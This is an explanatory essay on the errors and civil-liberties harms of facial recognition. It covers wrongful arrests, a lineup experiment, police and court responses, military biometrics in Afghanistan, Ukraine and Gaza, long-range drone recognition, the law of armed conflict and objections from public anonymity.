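A "93% match" is a similarity score, not a 93% chance that police have the right man. If one pair of strangers in ten million scored that high, a search of the 33 million faces in Florida's system in 2016 would return about three strangers on average. Even if the culprit were also on the list, each person on it would have only about a one in four chance of being him.

Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail in Kentucky in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. He alleges in a lawsuit that the detective, Ryan Kilmer, didn't adequately verify who the man at the bank was. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

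In a similar case in Britain, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton in January 2026 for a burglary about 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, the Guardian reported. Thames Valley Police had matched him with camera footage in a retrospective search, and he spent nearly ten hours in custody. The police had his picture only because they had arrested him in 2021 in a case that led to no charge. The force said its officers had also compared the pictures themselves, but that was another judgement about resemblance. Officers could have asked where he was on the day of the burglary before arresting him.

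None of these checks needed special skill or equipment. INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*, from an international network of civil liberties groups, argues that officers who have been given a match look for evidence that confirms it rather than evidence against it. If Dillon's complaint is accurate, his case fits that explanation particularly well, because the contrary evidence was already in the file.

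### How a lineup can seem to confirm a false match

In an American photo lineup, a witness usually looks at six pictures, one of the suspect and five of people known to be innocent, called fillers. The method works best when police suspect somebody for reasons unrelated to appearance, such as a fingerprint or a stolen phone. An innocent suspect then has no particular reason to look more like the culprit than the fillers do, so a witness who picks the suspect adds new evidence.

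Facial recognition software selects a suspect because it rates their face as similar to the culprit's, perhaps more similar than any other among millions. A witness who remembers the culprit well may therefore pick that person from a lineup even if they are innocent. Detectives then appear to have two independent pieces of evidence, a match and an eyewitness, when both come from the same resemblance. The problem is worse if the witness has only seen the video that supplied the probe image. The contractor who identified Robert Williams had seen only that video, and was in effect repeating the software's comparison less reliably.

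In July 2026 Argueta and colleagues, mostly at the University of Notre Dame, published what they describe as the first experiment on whether the size of the database affects the lineup. Each of 104 students studied a photograph of a "culprit", then had to sort eight other pictures correctly by whether they showed him. After a one-minute break, the student looked at six lineup pictures one at a time and decided whether any showed him.

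Some lineups included the culprit. In the others, the researchers replaced him with the most similar man the software could find in a database of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 mugshots. The five fillers stayed the same.

| Database searched | Look-alike chosen | Each filler chosen, on average | Nobody chosen (the right answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8% | 6% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 9% | 7% | 57% |
| 24,000 | 20% | 8% | 38% |

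With the smallest database, the look-alike was hardly more likely than any one filler to be falsely identified, but with the largest he was more than twice as likely. This matters because police know that fillers are innocent, so they can tell when a witness who picks one is wrong, but they have no such warning when a witness picks the look-alike.

The results also show how much less a lineup choice is worth after a search of a big database. When the real culprit was in the lineup, students chose him 54.9% of the time. Dividing that by the rate at which they chose the innocent look-alike gives a likelihood ratio for the choice:

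500 images: 54.9% ÷ 8.2% = 6.7

24,000 images: 54.9% ÷ 20.2% = 2.7

Suppose a person found by a facial recognition search has a 10% chance of being the culprit before the lineup. If the witness then chooses that person, the chance rises to 43% with the smallest database but only to 23% with the largest, and neither would be a good reason to arrest somebody.

The students who picked somebody were also slightly more confident when the look-alike came from the largest database, at 6.2 out of 10, compared with 5.4 for the middle database and 5.8 for the smallest. Only the difference from the middle database was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that bigger databases make witnesses more confident in their mistakes.

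The main result is less certain than it looks from the statistics. The 20% comes from 21 choices in 104 lineups, which contained only six different look-alikes, so one or two unusually close ones could account for much of the increase. All the pictures showed Black men, and the witnesses were students with nothing at stake who had seen the culprit's photographs minutes earlier.

The errors also rose oddly with database size. A tenfold increase made almost no difference, but a further fivefold increase more than doubled them. The average similarity score between the culprit and his look-alike followed the same pattern, rising from 0.18 to 0.25 and then to 0.41. The largest database came mainly from a later release of the mugshot collection. If that release listed some men under two names, a few of the "look-alikes" could have been the culprit himself, and the students who chose him would have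 been right. The researchers cleaned the records, so this may not be the explanation, but checking six pairs of pictures would be easy.

Still, the mechanism is very plausible, and real databases hold far more than 24,000 faces. Real witnesses may also have seen the culprit for only a few seconds, weeks earlier. In Dillon's case, police showed the lineup to a witness two months after the search, and the witness chose him, according to Right on Crime's *When technology gets it wrong*.

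### Rules on lineups in Detroit and Indiana

Robert Williams sued Detroit with the help of the ACLU, and the city settled in June 2024. It paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result or on a lineup that directly followed one. Before police put someone found through a search in a lineup, they now need independent, reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers and to audit the cases since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant.

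Indiana has put a similar rule into state law. Since 2026, police there may not hold a lineup for a suspect they identified with facial recognition unless other evidence supports a belief that the person committed the crime. Argueta and colleagues think such a law might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests.

It would probably have helped Woodruff, Robert Williams and Trevis Williams, if the police had no other evidence against them. It might not have helped Lipps or Osorio, because the public accounts of their cases mention no lineup. Its effect also depends on what counts as other evidence. Living in the same city as the victim is technically evidence, but it is true of hundreds of thousands of people. Detroit's requirement that the evidence be independent and reliable is better, because a prosecutor can ask whether that evidence would point to the suspect if nobody had run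 the search.

Another possible remedy is to choose fillers who look as much like the culprit as the suspect does. But this can make lineups less useful for convicting the guilty, because witnesses find it harder to tell the culprit from the fillers. Requiring other evidence before a lineup avoids this problem.

### Only a lead, according to policy

Police departments that have written rules on facial recognition mostly agree that a match alone doesn't justify an arrest. The NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026) tells investigators to treat a possible match as a lead and to find corroborating evidence before making an arrest. A second investigator and a supervisor also have to review the match. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that a search doesn't establish probable cause, the level of suspicion that American police need for an arrest. Detroit's former police chief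 James Craig estimated that the software would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it alone, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023).

In practice, detectives often ignore the rule. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) summarises a Washington Post investigation that found officers routinely arrested the software's most likely match without investigating first. The Post identified 15 departments in 12 states that had arrested people without independent evidence. Osorio says in his complaint that his arrest broke the Florence Police Department's lead-only policy. The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs the Florida system, says it trained officers never to treat results as matches, and it blames only the arresting officer for what happened to Dillon.

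The New York police say they have never arrested anyone solely because of a facial recognition result. Trevis Williams's arrest doesn't strictly contradict this, because the victim had also picked him from a lineup. But it shows how a department can follow a policy of treating matches only as leads and still have no independent evidence. In *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, Wessler (2024) makes this argument for the ACLU and warns that extra investigative steps can make the problem worse.

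Fargo had no policy or training on facial recognition when its detectives pursued Lipps, according to her lawsuit. It issued its first policy the day after Zibolski's apology. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026) requires officers to submit every picture of the suspect, which addresses the mistake with the fake card. Officers must also record what else they used to establish identity, such as bank records or phone data, and a supervisor must review the case before it goes to a prosecutor.

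Those rules would very likely have kept Lipps out of jail if officers had followed them. The policy's ban on using other police departments' software seems less useful, because the West Fargo police who ran the search were the ones who recognised how little it proved.

Lead-only rules can also miss searches that police didn't run themselves. In Reno, Nevada, a casino's security system matched Jason Killinger with a man the casino had banned, and an officer arrested him even though he was carrying identification. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) discusses whether the city is responsible. A department's policy should apply to any match that an officer relies on, whoever owns the cameras.

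### The Kentucky ruling

A detective who breaks an internal policy may face no more than retraining, but a lawsuit could have more serious consequences. On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, allowed Osorio's lawsuit against Kilmer to continue. Meredith wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

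Kilmer claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from lawsuits unless they violated a clearly established right. The judge refused to grant it at this stage. He also found good reason to believe that no court would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

The ruling is important but limited. At this early stage a judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, and Kilmer can still contest them. Other courts don't have to follow a district judge's decision. More importantly, the ruling covers only matches with no corroboration. Woodruff, whom the victim had picked from a lineup, lost her lawsuit in 2025 when a federal judge found that the detective had probable cause.

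Together, the two decisions could encourage detectives to hold a quick lineup after every search, because a witness's choice gives them legal protection. This would be bad because the lineup might repeat the software's mistake. The ACLU (2024) had argued in Woodruff's case that an identification is inherently suggestive if the suspect's only link to the crime is a face search. Courts that accept this argument would have to ask why the suspect was in the lineup, as Indiana's law already requires.

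### What judges and defendants learn about the search

A judge can't question a facial recognition match if police leave it out of the warrant application. Cleveland police investigating a murder used Clearview to search for a suspect, and the results included several people, one of them a man called Tolbert. They applied for a warrant to search his home without telling the judge about the software, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief raising concerns*. Officers found evidence there, but the trial judge excluded it and prosecutors appealed.

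Enforcing disclosure is harder to justify in Tolbert's case than in the wrongful arrests, because nobody has shown that the match was false, and excluding good evidence could let a murderer go free. The argument for excluding it is that police otherwise have little reason to be candid, and a judge who doesn't know that a lead is weak can't protect the next suspect, who may be innocent.

Police seldom tell defendants that facial recognition led to them, according to a 2024 Washington Post investigation of more than 1,000 cases. Some police reports said only that officers had identified the suspect "through investigative means". New York's police say they give information from searches to prosecutors, who must pass it on to the defence under the state's rules on evidence. In 2023 an appeals court in New Jersey went further and ordered prosecutors to give a defendant, Francisco Arteaga, details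 of the software and its error rates.

The most useful things to disclose to a defence lawyer are probably the original probe image, any edited version and the full candidate list, rather than the software's code. With these, the lawyer can see whether the picture was poor and whether somebody else on the list fits the description better. In Lipps's case, the probe image alone would have shown that police had searched with the wrong photograph.

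### How many wrongful arrests there have been

As of April 2026, the ACLU knew of 14 wrongful arrests in the United States, according to Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026). In June, Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* counted Dillon as the fifteenth. The April total seems to omit Trevis Williams and Osorio, because the ACLU of Maryland left New York and Kentucky off its list of states with known cases. Including them brings the total to at least 17. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* describes a man from North Carolina who spent three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children.

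Most of the people in these cases are Black. Six of the seven cases known in 2024 involved Black people, according to Biometric Update's *ACLU takes aim at police use of FRT*. Black people are about 14% of the American population, so fewer than one in 10,000 random samples of seven Americans would include six or more Black people.

That comparison doesn't show how much of the imbalance comes from the software, because police don't search for a random sample of the population. If half of all searches were for Black suspects, six or more of the seven would be Black by chance about 6% of the time. Higher false match rates for Black faces probably contribute, as do whom police search for and whose mugshots they hold. A careless investigation can harm anyone, including white people such as Dillon.

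Police and their supporters reply, with some justification, that these are a few mistakes among a very large number of searches. Florida's system alone was handling nearly 100,000 searches a year in 2016, so the 17 known cases nationwide since 2019 are a tiny share of searches. Police also arrested innocent people long before facial recognition existed, often because an eyewitness was wrong. A search can also clear a suspect.

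But most searches don't lead to an arrest, so the useful figure would be the share of arrests following a search in which police got the wrong person. Nobody knows how many arrests follow a search. If American police made 10,000 such arrests a year, the known wrongful arrests would be about 0.02% of them. If the public learned of only one wrongful arrest in 40, the true rate would be about 1%, or 100 people a year.

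Many cases probably stay hidden. People who never learn that police used facial recognition can't complain about it. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail in Maryland before her release in December 2021, but the ACLU publicised her case only in April 2026. Others may plead guilty to a lesser charge to get out of jail. Lipps faced eight felony charges, the most serious carrying up to ten years in prison, so a quick deal could have been tempting even though she was innocent.

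The known cases also involve people with unusually good proof of innocence. Dillon lived 300 miles from the crime, Woodruff was heavily pregnant, and Lipps had bank records from another state. An innocent man who lives near the shop, looks like the thief and was at home alone that evening has no such proof, and a local search is most likely to return someone like him. If a court convicts him, the police count his case as a success in their statistics.

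Facial recognition also brings suspicion on people who would otherwise have faced none. A detective in Fargo with only a description and a video would never have thought of a particular woman in Tennessee. A wider database puts more people at risk of arrest by a careless detective.

An audit could measure how often arrests that follow a facial recognition search are wrongful. Police forces would first need to record every search. Independent reviewers would then take a random sample of the resulting arrests, including those that ended in guilty pleas, and look for evidence of identity that didn't depend on anyone's judgement of a face. Detroit's audit of past warrants is a start, but it covers only one city. If 1% of these arrests were wrongful, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten wrongful arrests, enough to show whether the known cases are rare exceptions.

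## Facial recognition in war and military occupation

Armies use facial recognition to control who enters their bases, screen people at checkpoints, identify prisoners and the dead, find particular people from a distance, and help decide whom to attack. They often combine it with fingerprints and iris scans, which are more accurate but usually need the person to be within reach. Armies publish much less about their results than British police do, so most of the evidence comes from auditors, journalists and former soldiers.

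| Task | Typical search | Likely harm from a false match |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to a base | A worker against a list of known threats | A lost job, or detention |
| Screening at a checkpoint | Each passer-by against a watchlist | Detention and interrogation |
| Identifying a prisoner or a dead soldier | One picture against a large database | A false record, or a false death notice to a family |
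| Finding a named person from a tower or drone | Everyone in view against a watchlist | A raid on the wrong home |
| Supporting a decision to attack | A person in view against the intended target | Death |

A guard at a base gate can take fingerprints and ask questions before turning somebody away. A drone crew can do neither.

### Iraq and Afghanistan

American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan used a handheld device called HIIDE to photograph faces, scan irises and take fingerprints. The data went into ABIS, a central Defense Department database that came to hold records on at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan, according to Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*. A similar collection covered three million Iraqis, according to Zwanenburg's *Legal Issues Arising From the Military Use of AI-Supported Biometrics* (2026).

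An American guide for commanders in Afghanistan told them to enrol everybody living in their area and to record each person's address, occupation and tribe. The Pentagon reportedly aimed to cover 80% of Afghans, but the 2.5 million records amount to about 6% of the population.

Government auditors found that biometrics helped American forces capture or kill 1,700 people and keep 92,000 off military bases between 2008 and 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Biometric Technologies and Global Security* (2026). These are the best published figures on what an army gains, and they suggest that the main use was controlling access to bases. But they don't separate facial recognition from fingerprint and iris matching, or captures from killings. They also don't show how many matches were right, so the 92,000 would include any innocent person who lost a job on a base because of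 a false match.

US Special Operations Command has begun issuing Identifi, a new phone app that checks faces, voices, irises and fingerprints against ABIS, according to *SOCOM begins fielding new battlefield biometrics system* (Terrill, 2026). The app's maker hopes the Army and Marines will adopt it too.

### What the Taliban seized

Current and former American officials told The Intercept that the Taliban captured some HIIDE devices during their offensive in August 2021. This was dangerous because American forces had used the devices to identify Afghans who worked for them, as well as enemies. Two members of the US military told Human Rights Watch that each device could store at least several thousand profiles, which could include the American agency a person worked for.

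The clearest account of the Taliban using one comes from a former Afghan military commander, whom they held for 12 days that November. He told Human Rights Watch that they scanned his irises with a HIIDE device, took his fingerprints, and said they would kill him if the check showed he had been in the military. They found no match and eventually let him go.

His account suggests that the Taliban could operate the device, but not that they could search the central US database. Human Rights Watch also documented the killing or disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces in the first eleven weeks of Taliban rule. It did not establish that biometrics led to any of these cases, and the Taliban had other ways of finding people, such as lists of names and photographs at checkpoints.

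Afghan government databases may have been a bigger danger than the handheld devices. The army and police payroll held biometrics alongside home addresses and relatives' names. A former government adviser said that ministry staff lost access to it a week before Kabul fell and believed the Americans had removed the servers. Judges, however, believed the Taliban had used the Supreme Court's payroll data to find them. One said that Taliban members went to her mother's home, whose address was recorded only in that system.

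Some Afghans had anticipated the risk. Five of the six judges Human Rights Watch interviewed had hidden their profession when they registered for a national identity card, and a former deputy commander had registered as a farmer.

Military biometric devices also got out through carelessness. Members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, bought six used ones on eBay. On equipment last used in Afghanistan in 2012, they found the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, protected only by a well-documented standard password. According to Gizmodo, the Pentagon said it couldn't confirm the data were authentic and asked for the device back.

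The DoD Inspector General (2023) later found that some American biometric devices still couldn't encrypt their data, and that Pentagon policy didn't require proof that devices had been wiped before disposal. In December 2024 Congress gave the department 180 days to fix the policy. The Congressional Research Service reported in April 2026 that the new version was still unpublished, about ten months after the deadline. Special Operations Command began issuing its new phone app the following month.

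A safer design would keep most of the data off the device. Zwanenburg describes "ping and ring" networks, in which a query to another country's database returns only a reference number and a contact. An enemy who captured a handset that worked this way would learn little from it. But soldiers often work without a connection, and a device with no stored records can't identify anybody offline. A reasonable compromise would be to store a short list of wanted people and leave out everyone who had helped the army.

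### Ukraine and other states

Clearview AI gave Ukraine free access to its search engine soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The company said its collection included more than two billion pictures from VKontakte, a Russian social network, so it could identify soldiers who were not in any Ukrainian database. In April 2022, The Washington Post reported that Ukrainian officials had run more than 8,600 searches on dead or captured Russians in the first 50 days of the war. Volunteer hackers said they had used the results to tell 582 families that a relative had died, in some cases by sending them pictures of the body.

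Identifying the dead is one of the easier military uses of facial recognition to defend. The Geneva Conventions require armies to record details that help identify enemy dead, and families want to know what happened. But sending a mother a picture of her son's corpse is also psychological warfare, and a false match could subject her to this while her son is alive. She could discover the mistake if he phoned home, but mistakes about living prisoners are harder for outsiders to detect.

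By late 2023, according to Time magazine, more than 1,500 Ukrainian officials had access to Clearview and had used it to identify over 230,000 Russians. Nobody has published a check of how many of those identifications were right. Clearview is unusually hard to check because it takes names from web pages, some of which will have put the wrong name to a face.

Other armies are buying biometrics too. McConvey (2026), in *Union Biometrics scores major military, financial sector deals*, reports a large military order in South Korea for biometric access control, which can mean fingerprints rather than faces. Soldiers can also be targets of surveillance. Dawn Meyerriecks, a former CIA deputy director, said that around 30 countries had surveillance systems that could automatically track foreign military personnel and intelligence officers.

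### The West Bank and Gaza

Israel's use of facial recognition in the occupied Palestinian territories became public in 2019, according to the podcast Law and the Future of War. In 2021 the Washington Post described Blue Wolf, a phone app that Israeli soldiers in the West Bank used to photograph Palestinians and search for them in a database. The app showed a colour indicating whether the soldier should detain the person or let them go. Former soldiers said that units competed to take the most pictures.

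Amnesty International reported in 2023 that a second system, Red Wolf, scanned Palestinians at checkpoints in Hebron and added new faces to its database without consent. The Israeli army described its work in the West Bank as routine security operations and declined to discuss its capabilities.

A larger programme began in Gaza after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, according to a New York Times investigation reproduced in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI. The newspaper interviewed Israeli intelligence officers, military officials and soldiers. Military intelligence first used the software to look for Israeli hostages. After the ground invasion, it increasingly used the software to search for people with ties to Hamas and other armed groups.

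The programme used Google Photos and software from Corsight, which also supplies Essex Police. According to The Jerusalem Post, Corsight says on its website that it can recognise a face that is less than half visible, and its president has claimed success with drones, darkness and extreme angles. One Israeli officer said the technology had wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants. The Essex tests give some reason to believe the officer, because Corsight's software missed about half of the people it should have recognised from police vans on an ordinary English street.

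In the best-known detention, soldiers took the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha from a checkpoint on 19 November 2023. He says they beat and interrogated him over two days before returning him to Gaza. After his release, the army said it had intelligence about contacts between several civilians and armed groups. It declined to discuss the facial recognition programme with the New York Times, but said it makes significant efforts to minimise harm to uninvolved people.

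The software may have recognised Abu Toha correctly, although news reports usually describe the case as a facial recognition error. Israeli officials told the New York Times that the system identified him and then found him on a list of wanted people. If so, the mistake was in the list, and even perfect face matching would not have prevented his detention or protected others who were wrongly listed.

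Lavender, an Israeli system also separate from the facial recognition programme, reportedly used signs such as communication patterns to score each Palestinian in Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to an armed group. Emelie Andersin, of Leiden University, summarises the reporting in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*. Lavender recommended at least 37,000 targets in the first six weeks of the war with an error rate of about 10%, which would mean some 3,700 people wrongly marked. One source spent 20 seconds on each target, and in some cases the only check was that the target was male.

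The army denies using AI to identify militants and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. No public evidence shows that face matches fed into it, though Andersin considers what would happen if they did. It would be wrong to count all 3,700 as facial recognition errors, as some arguments about Gaza nearly do. The reported 20-second reviews are still relevant because they show how cursory a human check may be when an army wants targets quickly.

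### Recognising people from towers and drones

The main public evidence on long-range recognition comes from BRIAR, a programme run by IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. It aims to identify people from more than 300 metres away, through turbulent air, or from cameras on towers and drones angled down by more than 20 degrees, according to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025). Even people find it very hard to identify somebody in aerial footage.

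*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes FarSight, one of the leading systems. The programme's recordings come from up to 1,000 metres away and from drones up to 400 metres high. At those distances, air currents make a face shimmer and blur, so FarSight also uses people's walk and body shape.

FarSight first finds each person in a video and follows them, even when they pass behind somebody else. It then sharpens the face by combining several frames. Ordinary sharpening can add false features, so the researchers trained this step together with the recognition network, penalising changes that made people harder to identify. Separate networks then produce templates for face, gait and body shape. Finally, the system rates the quality of each and gives more weight to the better ones, so gait can count for more when the face is blurred.

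The researchers tested FarSight on 1,619 video clips of 424 people, searching databases of about 880 people. They set the threshold for a false positive rate of 1%. The table shows how often the system then missed a person who was in the database.

| Evidence used | Missed, face visible | Missed, face hidden or unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 57.1% | 82.5% |
| Gait | 75.9% | 78.3% |
| Body shape | 83.1% | 86.6% |
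| All three | 44.9% | 69.3% |

Combining the three helps a lot, and progress has been fast. The *FarSight* (2023) version missed 79.2% on the same test with faces visible. Sharpening contributed little to this progress. It cut misses from 52.4% to 49.9% in a separate test of face recognition.

Gait recognition is good at narrowing a search but bad at identifying the right person. It put the right person in the top 20 matches in 93% of searches, compared with 80% for face recognition. But when the system also had to reject strangers, gait alone missed three in four of the people it should have found. Armies will also have trouble using it, because they may have a photograph of a wanted man but are much less likely to have a good recording of him walking.

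NIST ran its own test in 2025, giving each system one frontal photograph of each person. FarSight missed 32%, another BRIAR team's system missed 54%, and two commercial systems missed 53% and 66%. The best program on mugshots misses about 0.06% when searching a database of 12 million. Good results on mugshots are therefore almost useless for predicting how well a system will recognise people from a drone.

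The false positives are a bigger problem than the misses. Suppose a drone with a list of 880 people watches 1,000 strangers and one wanted person. At FarSight's published rates for visible faces, it would raise about ten false alerts and would find the wanted person 55% of the time, so about one alert in 20 would be right. If the list grew to 10,000 people and the threshold stayed the same, the false positive rate would be about 11% by the exact form of the N × f rule, or about 110 false alerts.

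A drone could still use such alerts to decide where to look more closely. They would be a terrible basis for an attack.

FarSight does much better when it only has to confirm one person's identity. At a setting that wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000, it recognised the right person 83.1% of the time when the face was visible and 65.0% when it was not. If intelligence officers had already picked out a target by other means, the software could usefully warn them that they had the wrong person.

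### Why errors in war are harder to find

Police can measure accuracy by sending their own staff past a camera, because they know who those people are, but an army at a checkpoint often doesn't know the identities of the people it scans. A man without papers may be unable to prove that he isn't the militant on the screen, and the soldiers may never learn that the match was wrong. If an army kills someone because of a false match and records the person as the intended target, it counts the error as a success.

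The American wrongful arrests became known mainly because defendants such as Angela Lipps had lawyers who could get bank or phone records. People whom an army detains abroad may have no lawyer and no way to see the match. Outsiders know about errors in Gaza from a few soldiers and officials who chose to talk, and from Abu Toha, a writer with readers abroad, whose case attracted much more attention than a farmer's would have.

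Most people in these databases did not choose to be there. Zwanenburg doubts that consent is genuine when soldiers ask for it, or when people must enrol to receive humanitarian aid. People who can't refuse probably can't ask for a correction either, so a wrong name or a false report of militant ties can stay in the file for years.

Armies also tend to fight far from where their software was trained. Zwanenburg gives the example of a system developed mainly on white faces and then used in Africa. The police tests suggest that such a system would produce more false matches, and few armies will have the thousands of local volunteers needed to measure how many more.

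The United States could cheaply measure how often facial recognition falsely matches Afghans and Iraqis in field photographs. ABIS holds the face, fingerprints and irises of the same people, so analysts could run face searches and check the results against the fingerprints. This wouldn't show whether somebody deserved to be on a watchlist, which requires a separate review of the intelligence.

Kimery (2026), in *RAND warns security biometrics, digital ID can become tools for targeting*, reports that RAND researchers have proposed requiring security agencies to justify their need for biometric identification before they buy it. In Afghanistan, such a review might have covered what would happen to the records if the government fell.

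### The military case and the law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict requires armies to distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions before attacking, and avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. No treaty deals specifically with military biometrics, so lawyers have to apply these general rules.

Supporters of facial recognition argue that it helps armies obey the laws of war. Soldiers who can't tell who people are may detain every man of fighting age in a village, or attack somebody because he resembles the person they want. With a quick facial recognition search, they could let most of the villagers go home. Zwanenburg quotes the legal scholar Leah West, who argues that the law may require armies to use facial recognition if they have it, because it could "significantly reduce civilian casualties".

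This is a serious argument, and the FarSight results support one version of it. An army that already plans to attack a named person should want an extra check that can stop the attack, as long as passing it doesn't replace the other evidence. The results give much less support to searching a crowd for somebody to attack.

Little direct evidence supports the broader claim about detentions. The American totals cover people captured, killed or refused entry, not innocent people released. No army has published a comparison of how many civilians it detained or killed with and without facial recognition. Easier identification could lead an army to detain or attack more people in total, even if it made fewer mistakes per case.

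Facial recognition can identify a person, but soldiers need to know more than his name to decide whether they may lawfully attack him. In a war between uniformed armies, a soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's army, whatever his name is. A civilian who takes up arms for a day loses his protection from attack because of what he is doing. Facial recognition is most useful against members of armed groups who dress as civilians and whom an army has already identified. Even then, it can't show whether a known fighter has surrendered, left the group or been too badly wounded to fight.

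Objections to collecting faces by force have a firmer basis in the treaties. Article 31 of the Fourth Geneva Convention prohibits coercing civilians to obtain information from them. Andersin argues that this covers the scans at Gaza's checkpoints, where Israeli soldiers reportedly used gunfire to move people through. The argument is open to challenge because a camera can record a face while the person says nothing, so a face may not count as information that a person gives. Article 27, which entitles civilians to respect for their persons and honour, avoids that difficulty but is much vaguer.

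The Third Geneva Convention requires prisoners of war to give only their name, rank, date of birth and service number. On one reading, an army therefore can't compel a prisoner to provide biometrics. But a reliable record of who is in custody can protect prisoners from enforced disappearance.

Military necessity is a stronger justification for facial recognition in battle than in a long occupation. The International Court of Justice confirmed in 2024 that human rights treaties still apply under occupation, and West accepts that an army's duty to respect privacy grows as violence falls. An army that has run the same checkpoint for years has had time to narrow its watchlist, tell people what it collects and let them challenge mistakes. By that standard, routine face scanning in Hebron is harder to justify than using facial recognition to search for hostages in the first weeks of a war.

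The hardest case is a weapon that finds and attacks people by itself. The Congressional Research Service describes a possible weapon that would carry a database of approved targets and keep working if it lost contact with its operators. Supporters say it could be more precise than other weapons, while opponents consider it inherently unethical. The United States is not publicly known to have weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, but its policy doesn't prohibit developing them or adding biometrics to them.

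A weapon like that would depend entirely on the one-to-many search that FarSight does badly, and nobody would be there to reject the false alerts. The target could also wear make-up or a prosthetic to avoid recognition. Zwanenburg argues that biometric software isn't normally a weapon legally, but that building it into one triggers the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons.

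Less drastic uses need limits too. Daragh Murray, a legal scholar whom Zwanenburg cites, suggests that an assessment might find the risk of false matches acceptable by day but not at night. An army could set such a limit by testing its system on volunteers at the range and in the light expected in the field. It could publish the error rates without revealing whom it was looking for.

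## Objections that do not depend on errors

Some opponents would reject official use of facial recognition even if it never matched the wrong face. In a joint letter about American immigration agents scanning faces on the street, the privacy group EPIC (2025) argued that perfect accuracy would not make the scans any less disturbing. Greater accuracy may even strengthen this objection, because it would also help a government that wants to find its critics.

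### Anonymity in public places

The argument from anonymity has four steps:

1. Anybody can see a person in the street, but hardly anybody can name them or will remember them the next day.
2. People rely on this when they visit, say, an abortion clinic or a meeting of Alcoholics Anonymous.
3. Facial recognition lets police put names to strangers in seconds, at almost no cost.
4. Police shouldn't take this protection away from everybody in order to find a few people.

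When public facts about a person are hard to collect, American lawyers call the resulting protection practical obscurity. The US Supreme Court used the phrase in 1989, when it let the FBI withhold its summary of a man's criminal record from journalists. Courthouse files might have contained the same facts, but collecting them would have taken a lot of work, and the court held that this difficulty protected his privacy. A face in the street is also public, and before facial recognition it was similarly hard to connect with a name.

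London's live facial recognition cameras scanned more than 3,000 faces for every arrest in the year to September 2025. Nearly all belonged to people the police had no reason to look for. Big Brother Watch objects that the technology "treats millions of innocent people like suspects".

The police can reasonably reply that a live system deletes every face that doesn't match the watchlist and never produces a name for it. A woman who passes the camera on her way to a clinic remains as anonymous to the police as before. An officer could also lawfully stand on the same corner and compare everyone who walks by with a stack of photographs.

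The comparison with an officer is weaker than it sounds, because no officer could check thousands of passers-by against 2,000 photographs. The point about deletion is stronger, but depends on settings the police control. The same cameras could save every face or search a much longer list, and nobody walking past could tell. Independent audits of what the system stores and whom it looks for would show whether the reply holds in a particular town.

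Someone who doesn't trust the police could cover their face, which POST notes is allowed unless police have imposed an order against disguises. Doing so can still attract police attention. During a 2019 trial in Romford, east London, officers stopped a man who had covered his face as he passed the cameras, and fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour after he argued with them.

Deleting the faces that don't match anyone in the database protects very few people if nearly everyone is in it. The app that American immigration agents use draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). It emerged in 2024 that British police had run face searches on the passport database, which covers over 45 million people. An officer whose phone could search a database like that could identify most adults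 in the street.

Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch (2026) warned that handheld searches can "lift the veil of anonymity in public in a matter of seconds". That is true of a phone that searches passport photos, but a phone that searches only custody photos can't identify someone the police have never arrested. The anonymity objection is therefore much stronger against searches of national identity databases than against a short watchlist with prompt deletion.

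### Fear of being identified

People may also avoid lawful activities, such as protesting or attending a place of worship, because they expect the authorities to identify them. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. If enough people stay away, the technology does harm even if it leads to no arrests and the police never misuse it, because the effect depends on what people believe might happen to them.

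In the best-known case, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for taking part in peaceful protests. Police found pictures of the journey on the messaging service Telegram. They arrested Glukhin in the metro a week after the journey, and he said officers told him that facial recognition cameras had identified him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €280, for holding a one-man demonstration with a "quickly assembled object" without giving notice.

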